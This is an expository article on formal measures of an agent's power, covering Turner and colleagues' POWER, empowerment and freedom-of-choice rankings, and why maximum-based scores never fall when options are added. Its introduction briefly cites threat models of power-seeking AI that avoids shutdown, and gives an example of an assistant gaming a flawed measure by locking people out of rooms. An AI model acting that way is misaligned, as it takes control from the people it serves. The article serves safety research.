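# Why Maximum-Based Measures of Power Never Fall When Options Are Added, and Averaging Measures Can

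## What it means to add an option

A measure of power is a formula that assigns a number to how much an agent can do from its current situation. The agent may be a person, a robot or a computer program. Economists have worked on such formulas since the 1980s, mostly to compare people's freedom of choice. More recently, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have built their own to study machines that might gain control over their surroundings.

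Suppose a builder adds a door to a building and leaves every other door as it was. A person inside can still go everywhere they could before, and can now use the new door as well. A *maximum-based score* of that person's power can't fall, whatever the building looks like and wherever the door leads. It depends only on the best use the person could make of their options, so a useless door leaves it unchanged. An *averaging score* can fall because it is a mean over moves, paths or destinations, and the new door takes up some of the weight in that mean even if no sensible person would go through it.

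AI safety researchers have practical reasons to care whether a measure of power rises or falls when options are added. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many environments, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most goals make it optimal for the agent to keep a range of options open. Tarsney (2025), who defines power through inclusion between sets of options, describes the worry behind such results in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which is that a system with superhuman abilities that values power as a means might get it and leave humanity without any. Detecting that a system is gaining power requires a measure that rises when it does. Other researchers want to limit side effects by penalising an agent for closing off things that it or others could have done. Others would reward an AI assistant for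 keeping people's power high, so that people stay in control. A measure that moves in the wrong direction does damage in all of these uses. If it falls when a builder adds a door, it rises when someone bricks the door up again, and an assistant rewarded according to it could increase its reward by locking people out of rooms.

### States, policies and visits

Researchers usually model the agent's world as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set S of *states*, the situations the agent can be in, and a set A of *actions*, the moves it can make. A transition function T gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the agent lands in state s′ after taking action a in state s. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

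A *policy*, π, is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state, possibly by a random draw. A *reward function*, R, represents a goal by giving each state a number, which is higher the better the state serves the goal. *Discounting* gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1.

The last piece is the *visit distribution*, a discounted count of how often a policy visits each state from a given start. To compute it, follow the policy π from state s, write down the probability of being in each state at each step, multiply the figures for step t by γᵗ, and add up over all steps:

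f(s′) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s′ at step t), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

If a person starts in a lobby, walks to a stairwell, then to an office, and stays there forever, the visit distribution with γ = 0.9 is 1 for the lobby, 0.9 for the stairwell and 8.1 for the office. The entries always sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

The reward a policy earns is the sum of each entry in its visit distribution multiplied by the reward of that state. Because nothing else about the policy affects what it earns, Turner and colleagues formally define the agent's options at a state s as the set of visit distributions available from it, written F(s). They build F(s) from policies that make no random choices, since these include a best policy for every reward function. Two policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches have the same visit distribution, so F(s) counts them once. At a state the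 agent can never leave, all policies have the same visit distribution, so F(s) has one member.

### Pure additions

Call the world before the change M and the world after it M′. The change is a *pure addition* if M′ keeps every state and action of M, has at least one new action, and satisfies

T′(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a) for every old state s, every old action a and every state s′ of M.

M′ may also have new states, since a new door may lead to a new room. Turner and colleagues give every state the same list of actions, so a door that exists in only one room still adds an action to every state. In all the other states, the new action can do the same thing as an old one.

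A pure addition never removes anything from F(s). Pick any policy π in the old world and let the agent follow it in the new one, starting from an old state. Old actions in old states lead only to old states, with the old probabilities, so the agent never arrives anywhere that π does not cover. It visits the same states with the same probabilities at every step. Its visit distribution is therefore the one it had before, with a zero for each new state, and so

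F(s) in M ⊆ F(s) in M′.

The argument works just as well for policies that draw at random. Everything later about scores that cannot fall rests on this containment.

Many changes that people would loosely call "adding an option" don't meet the definition. If the builder has to move the stairs to make room for the new door, and the old action "go upstairs" now fails one time in ten, then some old visit distributions are no longer available, and a lower score may be right. The same is true of a door that lets burglars in or leads a rival to change plans, because the old actions may no longer lead where they used to once other players respond.

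The settings of the measure must also stay fixed. Some scores look a fixed number of steps ahead, and comparing a three-step score before the change with a five-step score after it alters two things at once. Changing the discount rate causes a similar problem. At γ = 0.5, the walk from lobby to office has entries 1, 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 1, 0.9 and 8.1. The person does the same thing in both cases, but neither list belongs to the set that contains the other. Walking to a room with more doors is not an addition either, because a pure addition changes the world while the agent's position stays fixed.

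### Weak and strict option inclusion

*Option inclusion* is a requirement on how a score responds to pure additions. Let m(s) be the score of state s before the addition and m′(s) its score afterward. The weak form requires that no pure addition lower the score, so m′(s) ≥ m(s). The strict form requires that every pure addition raise the score, so m′(s) > m(s).

Duplicate options are a problem for the strict form. A second door into the same room is a pure addition, but it leaves F(s) unchanged. One could apply the strict form only where F(s) grows. That would exclude duplicate doors, but not the harder case of a new option that nobody would want. Economists had the same debate about freedom of choice decades ago.

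### Counting options

Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, a lecture to the European Economic Association, separated the value freedom has for its own sake from its value as a means to other things. The usual practice in economics considers only the means: a menu of options is worth what the best thing on it is worth. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, tried to rank menus by freedom itself. They proposed three axioms, which Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, labels as follows:

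- Simple anonymity: any two menus with one option each offer equal freedom.
- Simple strict monotonicity: a menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of the two.
- Simple independence: if two menus both gain the same new option, or both lose an option they share, their ranking stays as it was.

Each of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms looks harmless, but together they leave only one possible ranking, which is by the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle "naive".

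An example with four options, w, x, y and z, shows how the axioms do this. By anonymity, {x} ties with {z}, so adding y to both means {x, y} ties with {y, z}. Also by anonymity, {y} ties with {w}, so adding z to both means {y, z} ties with {w, z}. Hence {x, y} ties with {w, z}, even though the two menus share no options. Strict monotonicity ranks {x, y} above {x}, and adding z to both ranks {x, y, z} above {x, z}. Repeating these steps ranks all menus by size, with menus of equal size tied and larger menus above smaller ones.

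This result comes mostly from anonymity, not from the strict axiom. If a ranking must treat all single options alike, it has little to go on except how many there are. Foster tested the strict axiom's role by replacing it with a weak version that lets a second option add nothing. Only counting and a trivial ranking, on which all menus tie, then survive. Foster next kept only the half of independence about adding an option to both menus. The possible rankings are then the ones that count up to some ceiling and stop. So strictness only rules out the trivial ranking and a ceiling of one.

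Sen's objection to counting options concerns their quality. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2020) quotes his example of a buyer who already has the offer of one car when the dealer adds a second that is much the same except for a defective gearbox. The number of options has doubled, but Sen thought the buyer could reasonably say that the opportunities had not improved in any way that matters, since the second car makes no better result possible. He added that "they are not any worse either".

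That remark shows how the weak and strict forms differ. The bad car is a counterexample to the strict form, because it is a new option that adds nothing worth having, but not to the weak form, because the good car is still on the lot. Gustafsson turns these two points into separate conditions. The first is that adding options never makes the freedom on offer less valuable. The second is that adding options does not make it more valuable either, if every new option is one that any rational person must rank below an existing option.

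Ranking menus by their best option fits both conditions. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, states a theorem that David Kreps proved in 1979. It applies to any transitive ranking that can compare every pair of menus and under which, whenever menu A is at least as good as menu B, A ties with the two menus pooled together. Any such ranking compares menus by their best options alone, according to some ordering of the individual options. If A contains the good car and B the bad one, Kreps's condition gives Sen's verdict. Such a ranking always satisfies the weak form and often violates the strict one.

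Foster also asks what happens if someone other than the agent picks from the menu, and in that case even the weak form fails. Say the menu has two options, worth 10 and 8 to the agent, and gains a third worth 3. If the agent picks, the menu is worth 10 before and after. If nature picks at random, its expected worth drops from 9 to 7. If an enemy picks, it drops from 8 to 3. Foster says the random case would "not be much of a freedom ranking", and the reason also applies to power. The agent's own abilities do not shrink in any of the three cases. The menu's worth drops in the last two because the agent can expect a worse result from a selection it does not make.

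### Is the strict form worth having?

In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu treat the weak form as uncontroversial for any sensible ranking of freedom, but report that the strict form is disputed. Their own proposal falls between the two. They call an option *essential* to a menu if removing it would reduce the freedom the menu offers. To compare two menus, they pool them and count how many of the pool's essential options each menu contains. If every option is always essential, this method simply counts the options in each menu. If exactly one option in each menu is essential, and no option becomes essential because the menu grows, the method ranks menus by their best option.

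Other economists have found middle positions that do not depend on anyone's preferences. Ryan describes a rule by Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert that treats options as points in space, where a new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the region the old ones span. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a rule that groups similar options and counts the groups. A second blue bus adds little or nothing under rules like these, however good it is, because it is so similar to the first. The rules therefore satisfy the weak form but not the strict one.

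Some writers defend the strict form, holding that freedom valued for its own sake must grow with every option, whatever the option is like. Ordinary usage gives them some support. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals on behalf of patients. A large majority answered as if they ranked freedom by the number of hospitals on the menu. When the question was which menu was best overall, rules based on hospital quality dominated, though people varied a good deal. More than 80 per cent also preferred, at least once, a menu they thought offered more freedom even though its best hospital was no better than the other menu's.

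Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which depends on what an agent can get from its options, even though people seem to understand "more freedom" as "more options". A defective car gets the buyer nothing, so there is no obvious reason for a measure of power to rise when one is added to the menu. The requirement should therefore be the weak one, that adding an option never lowers measured power.

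Gustafsson shows that the weak form belongs to a set of conditions that cannot all be true, which may be a problem. Gustafsson's example has three options: get an insurance policy free, buy the same policy, or go without.

1. The full menu offers exactly as good freedom as the free policy alone. It cannot offer worse, since the free policy is still on it. It cannot offer better, since any rational person would take the free policy over the other two.
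2. The full menu offers at least as good freedom as the menu {buy, go without}, by the weak form again.
3. The menu {buy, go without} offers better freedom than having to buy, since reasonable people differ over which to choose.
4. It follows that having to take the free policy offers better freedom than having to buy. But with only one option there is no freedom of choice in either case, so neither should come out ahead.

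Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has no value for its own sake. For a measure of power, it is easier to drop the premise that all one-option menus tie, since someone stuck with a free policy is better placed, for most purposes, than someone stuck with paying for it. A measure that scores each menu by its best option under each reasonable set of preferences, then averages the scores over those preferences, satisfies all of Gustafsson's other conditions together. The weak form and Sen's point about the gearbox still hold.

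### The hub example

One small building is enough to test every kind of score. The agent starts in a hub with two doors, each leading to a room. Each room has eight exits, each leading to its own final state, where the agent stays forever. The agent cannot go back, and it cannot wait in the hub or in a room. That makes 19 states: the hub, two rooms and 16 final states.

From the hub, the agent chooses a room and then an exit, so F(hub) has 16 members. With γ = 0.9, each member puts 1 on the hub, 0.9 on one room and 8.1 on one final state.

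The original building can be extended in two separate ways. In one, a new third door in the hub opens into a closet, which the agent reaches in one step. The closet is a *dead end*, a state where the agent stays and has no further choices. In the other, the third door opens onto a one-way corridor of ten cells. Each of the first nine cells leads only to the next, and the tenth is a dead end.

| | Original | With closet | With corridor |
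|---|---|---|---|
| States | 19 | 20 | 29 |
| Doors out of the hub | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Members of F(hub) | 16 | 17 | 17 |

Both are pure additions, since the two old doors lead where they always led and all 16 old visit distributions are still in F(hub). The closet adds one new distribution, with 1 on the hub and 9 on the closet. The corridor also adds only one, because an agent that enters it has no more decisions to make. That distribution has 1 on the hub, 0.9 on the first cell, 0.81 on the second and so on, with about 3.49 on the tenth cell, where the agent ends up.

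Neither dead end is bad in itself. The agent is just as stuck in any of the 16 final states, and the new door would help an agent whose goal was to sit in the closet. But each old door leaves the agent eight endings to choose from, while the new door leaves it only one, which is one step away if the door opens onto the closet and ten steps away if it opens onto the corridor.

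## Why optimal value and average optimal value cannot fall

A pure addition keeps every old visit distribution in F(s) and may add new ones. The best member of a set is never worse than the best member of any of its subsets, so neither optimal value nor POWER, its average over many goals, can fall.

### The proof for a single goal

Write a reward function as a list r with one number per state. Then f · r stands for the reward that a policy with visit distribution f earns. *Optimal value* is the most that any policy can earn from s:

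V*(s) = max of f · r over all f in F(s)

Now take a set X of visit distributions that lies inside a larger set X′.

1. Let f* be the member of X that earns the most under r.
2. Because X lies inside X′, f* is also a member of X′.
3. The best member of X′ earns at least as much as every other member, including f*.
4. So the maximum over X′ is at least the maximum over X.

To finish the proof, let X be F(s) before the addition and X′ be F(s) after it. The new states need rewards too, but the old visit distributions are zero in the entries for those states, so the value of each old policy is unchanged. If the closet in the hub example had a reward of minus a million, the agent would stay out of it.

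At γ = 0.9, an agent that gets a reward of 1 in one particular final state and 0 everywhere else has an optimal value of 8.1 at the hub, with or without the closet. For an agent that gets a reward of 1 only in the closet, the optimal value at the hub rises from 0 to 9 when the builder adds the door.

### Averaging over goals

Optimal value for one goal is a poor measure of power, since an agent can be well placed to achieve that goal but unable to achieve others. Turner and colleagues therefore average optimal value over a distribution D of reward functions. The proof above holds for each reward function separately, so none of the values being averaged can fall. As long as their weights stay fixed, the average can't fall either.

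Average optimal value has two flaws as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the starting state, over which the agent has no control, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the entries of a visit distribution sum to 1/(1 − γ). Turner and colleagues correct both in their definition of *POWER*:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the mean over reward functions R drawn from D. Without the starting visit, the entries of a visit distribution sum to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front scales that sum to 1. In the walk from lobby to office, the entries 0.9 and 8.1 become weights of 0.1 and 0.9. POWER is therefore the highest weighted average of future rewards the agent can get, averaged over goals. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

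Neither correction can reverse the inequality. R(s) is the same for every policy, and the addition doesn't change it because the agent still starts in s. The factor (1 − γ)/γ is positive and depends only on γ. At γ = 0 and γ = 1, where the formula is undefined, POWER is defined as its limit, and taking limits preserves "at least as large".

Turner and colleagues compute POWER for three small layouts, each of which adds an option to the one before. Suppose every state has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. An agent locked in a study has a POWER of 0.5, the mean of one draw. Adding a door to a side room from which the agent must come straight back raises POWER to (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or 0.588. Letting the agent stay in the side room raises it again, to 2/3.

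### The hub example in numbers

At γ = 1, only the state where the agent ends up matters, because the agent takes a few steps to reach it and then stays there forever. With independent uniform rewards, POWER at the hub is then the expected maximum of 16 draws. The chance that all n draws are below x is xⁿ, so the expected maximum is n/(n + 1). POWER is therefore 16/17, or 0.941, for the original building. With the closet, there are 17 places to end up, and POWER is 17/18, or 0.944.

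The closet has the highest of the 17 rewards in one case out of 17, and it then exceeds the second-highest by 1/18 on average, so the rise is 1/17 × 1/18 = 1/306. In the other 16 cases, the agent ignores the closet and loses nothing.

POWER had little room to increase. Turner and colleagues show that it cannot exceed the expected highest reward among all states, which is 0.95 for 19 uniform draws. An agent would reach this limit if it could move directly to any state and stay there.

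An impatient agent gains more from the new door. As γ approaches 0, only the next state matters, so POWER at the hub approaches the expected maximum of two draws before the door is added and of three draws afterward.

| POWER at the hub | Original | With closet | With corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ close to 0 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| γ = 1 | 0.941 | 0.944 | 0.944 |

The closet and the corridor tie in both rows, but not at discount rates in between. At γ = 0.9, an agent in the closet gets the closet's reward at every step. An agent in the corridor gets a weighted average of ten rewards, with a weight of 0.387 on the last cell and 0.1 or less on each of the others. An average of ten random rewards is seldom near 1, and the old doors already give about 0.9 for a typical goal. The corridor door therefore adds almost nothing at this discount rate, though POWER still rises slightly because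 a few goals have high rewards all along the corridor.

### Options that add nothing

A duplicate door doesn't change POWER because it doesn't change F(s), but POWER can also stay the same when F(s) grows. Suppose the builder adds a chute to the hub that drops the agent into either of the two rooms with equal probability. A policy that uses the chute must specify an exit for each room, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 new visit distributions. F(hub) grows from 16 members to 80, yet POWER stays the same at every discount rate. Each new member is an equal mixture of two old ones, one through each room, so its value is the average of their values and can't exceed the larger of the two.

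Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution *non-dominated* if, for some reward function and some discount rate, it earns strictly more than every other member of F(s). The others are dominated, including the 64 ways of using the chute. Adding an option can change which ones are dominated, as in the previous example of the study and side room. While the agent can't stay in the side room, walking back and forth is the best policy for anyone who likes that room. Once the agent can stay there, walking back and forth is never the only best policy. At γ = 0.9, its visit distribution is a mixture of 47 per cent staying in the study and 53 per cent moving to the side room for good.

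Their Lemma E.12 uses this to weaken the condition for the score not to fall. Write ND(X) for the non-dominated members of X.

- If X′ contains ND(X), the maximum over X′ is at least the maximum over X, for every reward function.
- If X′ also lies inside X, the two maximums are equal.

The proof requires every reward function to have a non-dominated policy among its best policies. Suppose several visit distributions tie for the most reward. A tiny change to the rewards, in almost any direction, makes one of them strictly better than the others in the tie. If the change is small enough, that distribution also stays better than everything outside the tie. It was among the best under the original rewards, and it is non-dominated because it is strictly the best under the changed ones.

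The lemma also covers changes that aren't pure additions. If the builder replaces the chute with the closet door, the agent loses 64 visit distributions but keeps the 16 non-dominated ones, and POWER at γ = 1 rises from 16/17 to 17/18. Sen's car with the defective gearbox is also dominated, provided no reasonable goal calls for a broken gearbox, so a dealer could withdraw it without reducing the buyer's score.

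For γ between 0 and 1, POWER strictly rises when at least one new visit distribution is non-dominated in the enlarged set and D is broad enough to include goals for which that distribution is best. If D contains only one goal, such as reaching the third exit of the left room, the closet adds nothing to POWER even though it is non-dominated.

### Why this average is safe

Although averaging is the usual reason a score falls when options are added, POWER averages over goals, and only after finding the best policy for each one. The weights in that average are assigned to goals, so a new option doesn't change them.

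A person is equally likely to turn out to want quiet or light. The left room is worth 10 if the person wants quiet and 2 if the person wants light, while the right room is worth 4 and 8, respectively. A builder then adds a closet worth 6 for quiet and 0 for light.

| | Quiet | Light | Mean over goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best room, before | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Best room, after | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Average room, before | 7 | 5 | 6 |
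| Average room, after | 6.7 | 3.3 | 5 |

The last step in all four rows is to average over the two goals. The bottom two rows fall because they also average over rooms, and the closet has a third of the weight in that average.

Turner and colleagues prove more generally that the average still cannot fall if any increasing function is applied to the best result for each goal before averaging. A score could therefore measure the share of goals for which the agent can earn at least some target amount, or give extra weight to goals that are going badly.

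This guarantee, however, requires the old states' rewards to have the same joint distribution under D before and after the addition. Drawing each state's reward independently meets this condition, because a new state's draw doesn't affect the others. Picking one state at random as the goal violates it, because every new state takes some probability from the old ones, so average reachability can fall. The agent must also follow its best policy for each goal; the version of POWER for imperfect policies has no such guarantee.

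Within those limits, the result holds for every bounded D, whereas which of two different states has more POWER can depend on D. For example, a distribution that puts all the reward on a dead end gives that dead end the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore reassign the rewards among the states in every possible way and count how many of the resulting versions of D favor each state. If one state's options include a copy of another's, with the states relabelled, it has more POWER than the other in at least as many versions as it has less. Some versions may still favor the other state. A pure addition requires no such count, because the old options themselves are still available, not just a copy of them.

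### When a larger set must help someone

Conversely, if an agent gains an option that it could not already produce by mixing old ones, it must be able to do better on some goals. Tarsney proves this for decision trees, in which an agent passes through a series of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Each strategy gives a *lottery*, meaning a probability for every outcome. One situation offers at least as much power as another if its set of lotteries includes the other's, and strictly more if it also contains further lotteries.

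An agent may choose its strategy by a random draw, so any mixture of two available lotteries is also available. This makes the set of available lotteries *convex*. With three possible outcomes, all conceivable lotteries form a triangle, with a corner for each certain outcome, and the available ones form a patch without dents or holes. If a new lottery lies outside the patch, a straight line can separate it from the patch. An agent whose utility function (a number for how good each outcome is) increases at right angles to that line, toward the new lottery, prefers the new lottery to everything in the patch. With more than three outcomes, a flat surface called a hyperplane replaces the line.

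Suppose the agent could already get the first or the second outcome for certain, and a new option gives it a 60 per cent chance of the third and a 40 per cent chance of the first. If it values the third outcome at 1 and the others at 0, its best expected utility rises from 0 to 0.6. The new option is still the best if each of those utilities shifts by less than 0.3, so it raises the best expected utility for a range of goals.

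The same argument applies to losses. If a change takes away a lottery that the agent can't rebuild by mixing others, the best achievable result gets worse for some goals. So the best result never gets worse for any goal exactly when the agent can still produce all its old lotteries. The chute gives the agent no new lottery, because an agent in the hub could already do what the chute does by tossing a coin.

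Tarsney uses the argument to predict the choices of an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are drawn at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, give every range of utilities some chance, and give probability zero to an agent that is indifferent to everything. Suppose this agent chooses between two situations, one of which includes all the lotteries of the other and more. By Tarsney's Proposition 1, it is strictly more likely to choose the larger set, but not certain to, because for many goals the extra lotteries are useless and the agent is indifferent. With uniform rewards at γ = 1, the closet is useless for 16 goals in 17.

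A stronger relation, *interiority*, removes those exceptions. It holds if the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger one without touching its boundary. The larger set then contains every lottery close to the best one in the smaller set, so any agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes can do better by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This is Tarsney's Proposition 2.

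For example, an agent with poor aim can try for any of three outcomes, but it succeeds only 80 per cent of the time and gets each of the other two 10 per cent of the time. A tool that makes its aim perfect helps with any goal. If one outcome is worth 1 and everything else 0, the agent would accept any chance below 20 per cent of ending up with nothing in exchange for the tool.

### Is the result a tautology?

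Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, complains that some definitions make it "tautological that power would be instrumentally valuable to have". If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition. Free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, but nobody concludes from this that a superintelligent AI will have them.

Tarsney replies that his propositions are elementary but not empty. Unlike Gallow's definition, which refers to the ends an agent happens to have, the inclusion of lotteries doesn't refer to any ends. The propositions also imply that agents may give something up or take risks for a better position, as the one with poor aim would. And they cover several cases that people usually argue for one by one. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and if a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing,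 staying alive keeps that lottery available. An agent that learns something for free can still act as if it had not, so free information never shrinks its set of lotteries.

Gallow has a point that knowing extra options don't hurt is little help in predicting what an agent will do when it must give something up to get them. But the result is useful for judging measures because it assumes so little. If a score falls when options are added and nothing else changes, it cannot be a fixed average of the best the agent can do, however strange the goals we average over.

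Gallow also objects to the idea that more options are always worth having, because a longer menu takes longer to read and other people may resent whoever holds it. These drawbacks are real, but neither comes from a pure addition. Reading the menu delays the agent's arrival at its old destinations, and resentful people change what its old actions lead to.

### Pairs that inclusion cannot rank

Inclusion is of little use for most real choices, because they involve giving something up. Tarsney proves that, without further assumptions about goals, no ranking of all situations can reliably predict which one an agent with random goals will prefer.

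His proof uses two situations, shown here with ten outcomes. In the first, the agent rules out one outcome and has an equal chance of each of the other nine. In the second, it picks one outcome to have a 3/12 chance, and each of the others has a 1/12 chance. An agent that is easy to please, with nine outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, gets an expected value of 1 in the first situation by ruling out the bad outcome, and 0.917 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0, gets 0.111 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Which situation offers more power depends on which kind of agent is more common.

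POWER can rank every pair of states only once someone has chosen D, and the ranking depends on that choice. With independent uniform utilities, the average best result is 0.545 if the agent can rule out one outcome and 0.568 if it can boost one. A distribution with mostly easy-to-please agents reverses the order. Two researchers who choose different distributions can therefore disagree about which of two positions is stronger, while agreeing that adding an option never lowers the POWER of either.

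### More power, but less often the best choice

A higher average doesn't mean that more goals benefit. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which an agent at a fork can go north or northeast. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the northeastern state has a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north is optimal for only 1/3 of goals.

The same numbers arise in a small building. The northern door leads to a lounge, where the agent can stay forever or walk to a landing. The northeastern door leads straight to the landing, which has two exits to final states. The agent can end up in three places from the lounge and two from the landing, so its POWER is the expected maximum of three draws in the lounge and of two on the landing.

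If the lounge has the highest reward of the three, which happens for a third of goals, the agent should go north and stay there. Otherwise the best place is behind the landing, and walking through the lounge delays the agent by a step. This delay doesn't affect POWER at γ = 1, because one step is negligible over an endless future. But it still makes the route through the lounge slightly worse, so the landing is better for most goals by a tiny margin. For the remaining third, the lounge is better by a wide margin, 1/4 per step on average. A third of 1/4 is 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. Turner and colleagues say that the share of goals for which an action is optimal behaves like a median, while POWER is a mean.

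The fork does not contradict the proof, because it compares two different states. But a longer list of destinations is easy to mistake for a larger set of options. From the lounge the agent can reach both final states behind the landing, but it reaches them one step later than from the landing, so its visit distributions are not the ones available from the landing.

With a longer delay, the mistake can reverse even the ranking by POWER. Compare a junction next to two final states with a distant spot where a passage of ten cells leads to the same two final states and a third. At γ = 1 the distant spot has more POWER, 0.75 against 0.667. At γ = 0.9 the final states carry only 35 per cent of the weight from the distant spot, and the agent has no choices on the way, so its POWER there is 0.587, while the junction's is still 0.667. Adding a third final state but moving all three ten steps away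 changes the old options, and the agent may well lose power.

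## Why empowerment cannot fall, and fixed-input information can

Unlike POWER, *empowerment* doesn't require anyone to choose a distribution over goals. It treats the agent's surroundings as a communication channel, with actions as inputs and later states as outputs, and measures in bits how far the agent's choice of actions could determine the state that follows. It is also a maximum-based score, so no pure addition can lower it. If we drop the maximum and assume instead that the agent takes every action equally often, adding even a duplicate door can lower the score.

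### Entropy, information and capacity

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, build the measure up from *entropy*, which is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair draw from 16 possibilities has 4 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. *Conditional entropy*, H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two. For an action A and the state S that follows it,

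I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The first term is large if many different states might follow, and the second is small if each action has a predictable result. Mutual information is therefore high when the agent's actions have varied and reliable effects. If the agent lands in a random state whatever it does, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero.

Mutual information also depends on how often the agent takes each action. Someone who always opens the left door produces no information, even if the right door is unlocked. *Channel capacity* removes this dependence by taking the maximum over all possible action probabilities p(a), while the effects of each action stay fixed:

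C = max of I(A; S) over all p(a)

### From capacity to empowerment

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, restate the definition that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. The n-step empowerment of a state s is the capacity of the channel from the agent's next n actions to the state it is in after the last of them:

Eₙ(s) = max of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | S₀ = s) over all p(a₁, …, aₙ)

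In this version, the agent chooses all n actions in advance and doesn't react to what happens along the way. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment measures potential influence because it takes a maximum. The action probabilities that achieve the maximum need not resemble the agent's actual behavior, so an agent can have high empowerment while sitting still.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is log₂ of the number of states the agent can be in after n steps. Each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so H(Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ) is zero and the information equals the entropy of the final state. That entropy is highest when all the reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ of their number. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action sequence for each state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability.

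The hub in the running example has 16 final states two steps away, so its two-step empowerment is 4 bits. Adding the closet means the agent can be in any of 17 states after two steps, which raises empowerment to log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits. Adding the corridor instead has the same effect, because the agent can reach the corridor's second cell in two steps. One-step empowerment rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits in both cases. Empowerment is the same with the closet as with the corridor for every number of steps, whereas POWER at γ = 0.9 differs between them.

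In a noisy world, one can read the score as the logarithm of an effective number of reachable states. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) computed it for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, where each move has a 20 per cent chance of going in a random direction. Three-step empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 *nats* (natural-logarithm units, each about 1.44 bits), or about 5 to 16 effective states. It was generally high in the middle of the grid and low in the corners. It also rose near a waiting passenger, because the "pick up" action does nothing elsewhere.

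### The proof

Suppose a builder makes a pure addition to the agent's world, and n stays the same.

1. Let p* be the distribution over old action sequences that achieved the maximum before the addition.
2. In the new world, the agent can still use p*, giving probability zero to every sequence that contains the new action.
3. The old actions have the same results as before, so each old sequence gives the same distribution over final states, and p* yields the same information.
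4. The new empowerment is a maximum over all distributions, including p*, so it is at least as large as the old.

The proof also works for an agent that reacts to what it sees along the way, since it can still follow any of its old rules and never take the new action.

Salge and colleagues often measure influence on the agent's sensor readings instead of the state itself. In that case, the addition must also leave the readings from the old actions unchanged to guarantee that empowerment doesn't fall. If the new door lets in so much sun that the agent's camera can no longer distinguish the exits, the old actions produce different readings, and empowerment may fall.

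The horizon n must stay fixed because empowerment can fall as n grows. Jung and colleagues describe a small world with three states and two actions, in which the third state is a trap. For the first state, the effective number of reachable states is 1.71 at one step, 2.17 at two and 2.02 at five. It is lower at five steps than at two, even though the builder has removed nothing, because the agent has less control over exactly where it ends up.

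### Dropping the maximum

Now suppose the agent picks each action with equal probability. Two actions that lead to different states carry 1 bit of information. If a third action is added that duplicates the first, the agent ends up in the first state two-thirds of the time, and the entropy of the resulting state drops to 0.918 bits. Each action has only one possible result, so the information drops to 0.918 bits as well.

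If the third action instead leads to either state with equal probability, the two states stay equally likely, with an entropy of 1 bit. But this action is chosen a third of the time, which leaves an average of 1/3 of a bit of uncertainty about the state even when the action is known. The information drops to 0.667 bits.

| Bits carried by the agent's action | Equal probabilities | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
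| Two actions, two different results | 1 | 1 |
| Plus a duplicate of the first | 0.918 | 1 |
| Plus an action with a random result | 0.667 | 1 |
| Plus an action with a new result of its own | 1.585 | 1.585 |

Capacity stays at 1 bit in the second and third rows. It can't exceed 1 bit with only two possible results, and the agent can still get 1 bit by ignoring the new action. The score with equal probabilities can also rise, as in the last row, so someone who tests it only on useful new options won't notice that it can fall.

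The same thing happens in the hub. When the agent chooses doors and exits uniformly at random, adding a second door to the left room lowers two-step information from 4 bits to 3.918. Adding instead the chute that drops the agent into either room at random lowers it to 3.667. Empowerment stays at 4 bits in both cases.

Adding more duplicates lowers fixed-probability information further. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. With equal probabilities, the information is about 0.05 nats, close to the zero it would be if all 100 actions led to the same state. Empowerment is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, because the agent can choose the last action half the time. This is the result of starting with two actions that lead to different states and adding 98 copies of one of them. The fixed-probability information loses more than nine-tenths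 of its value, even though the agent has the same control over which state follows.

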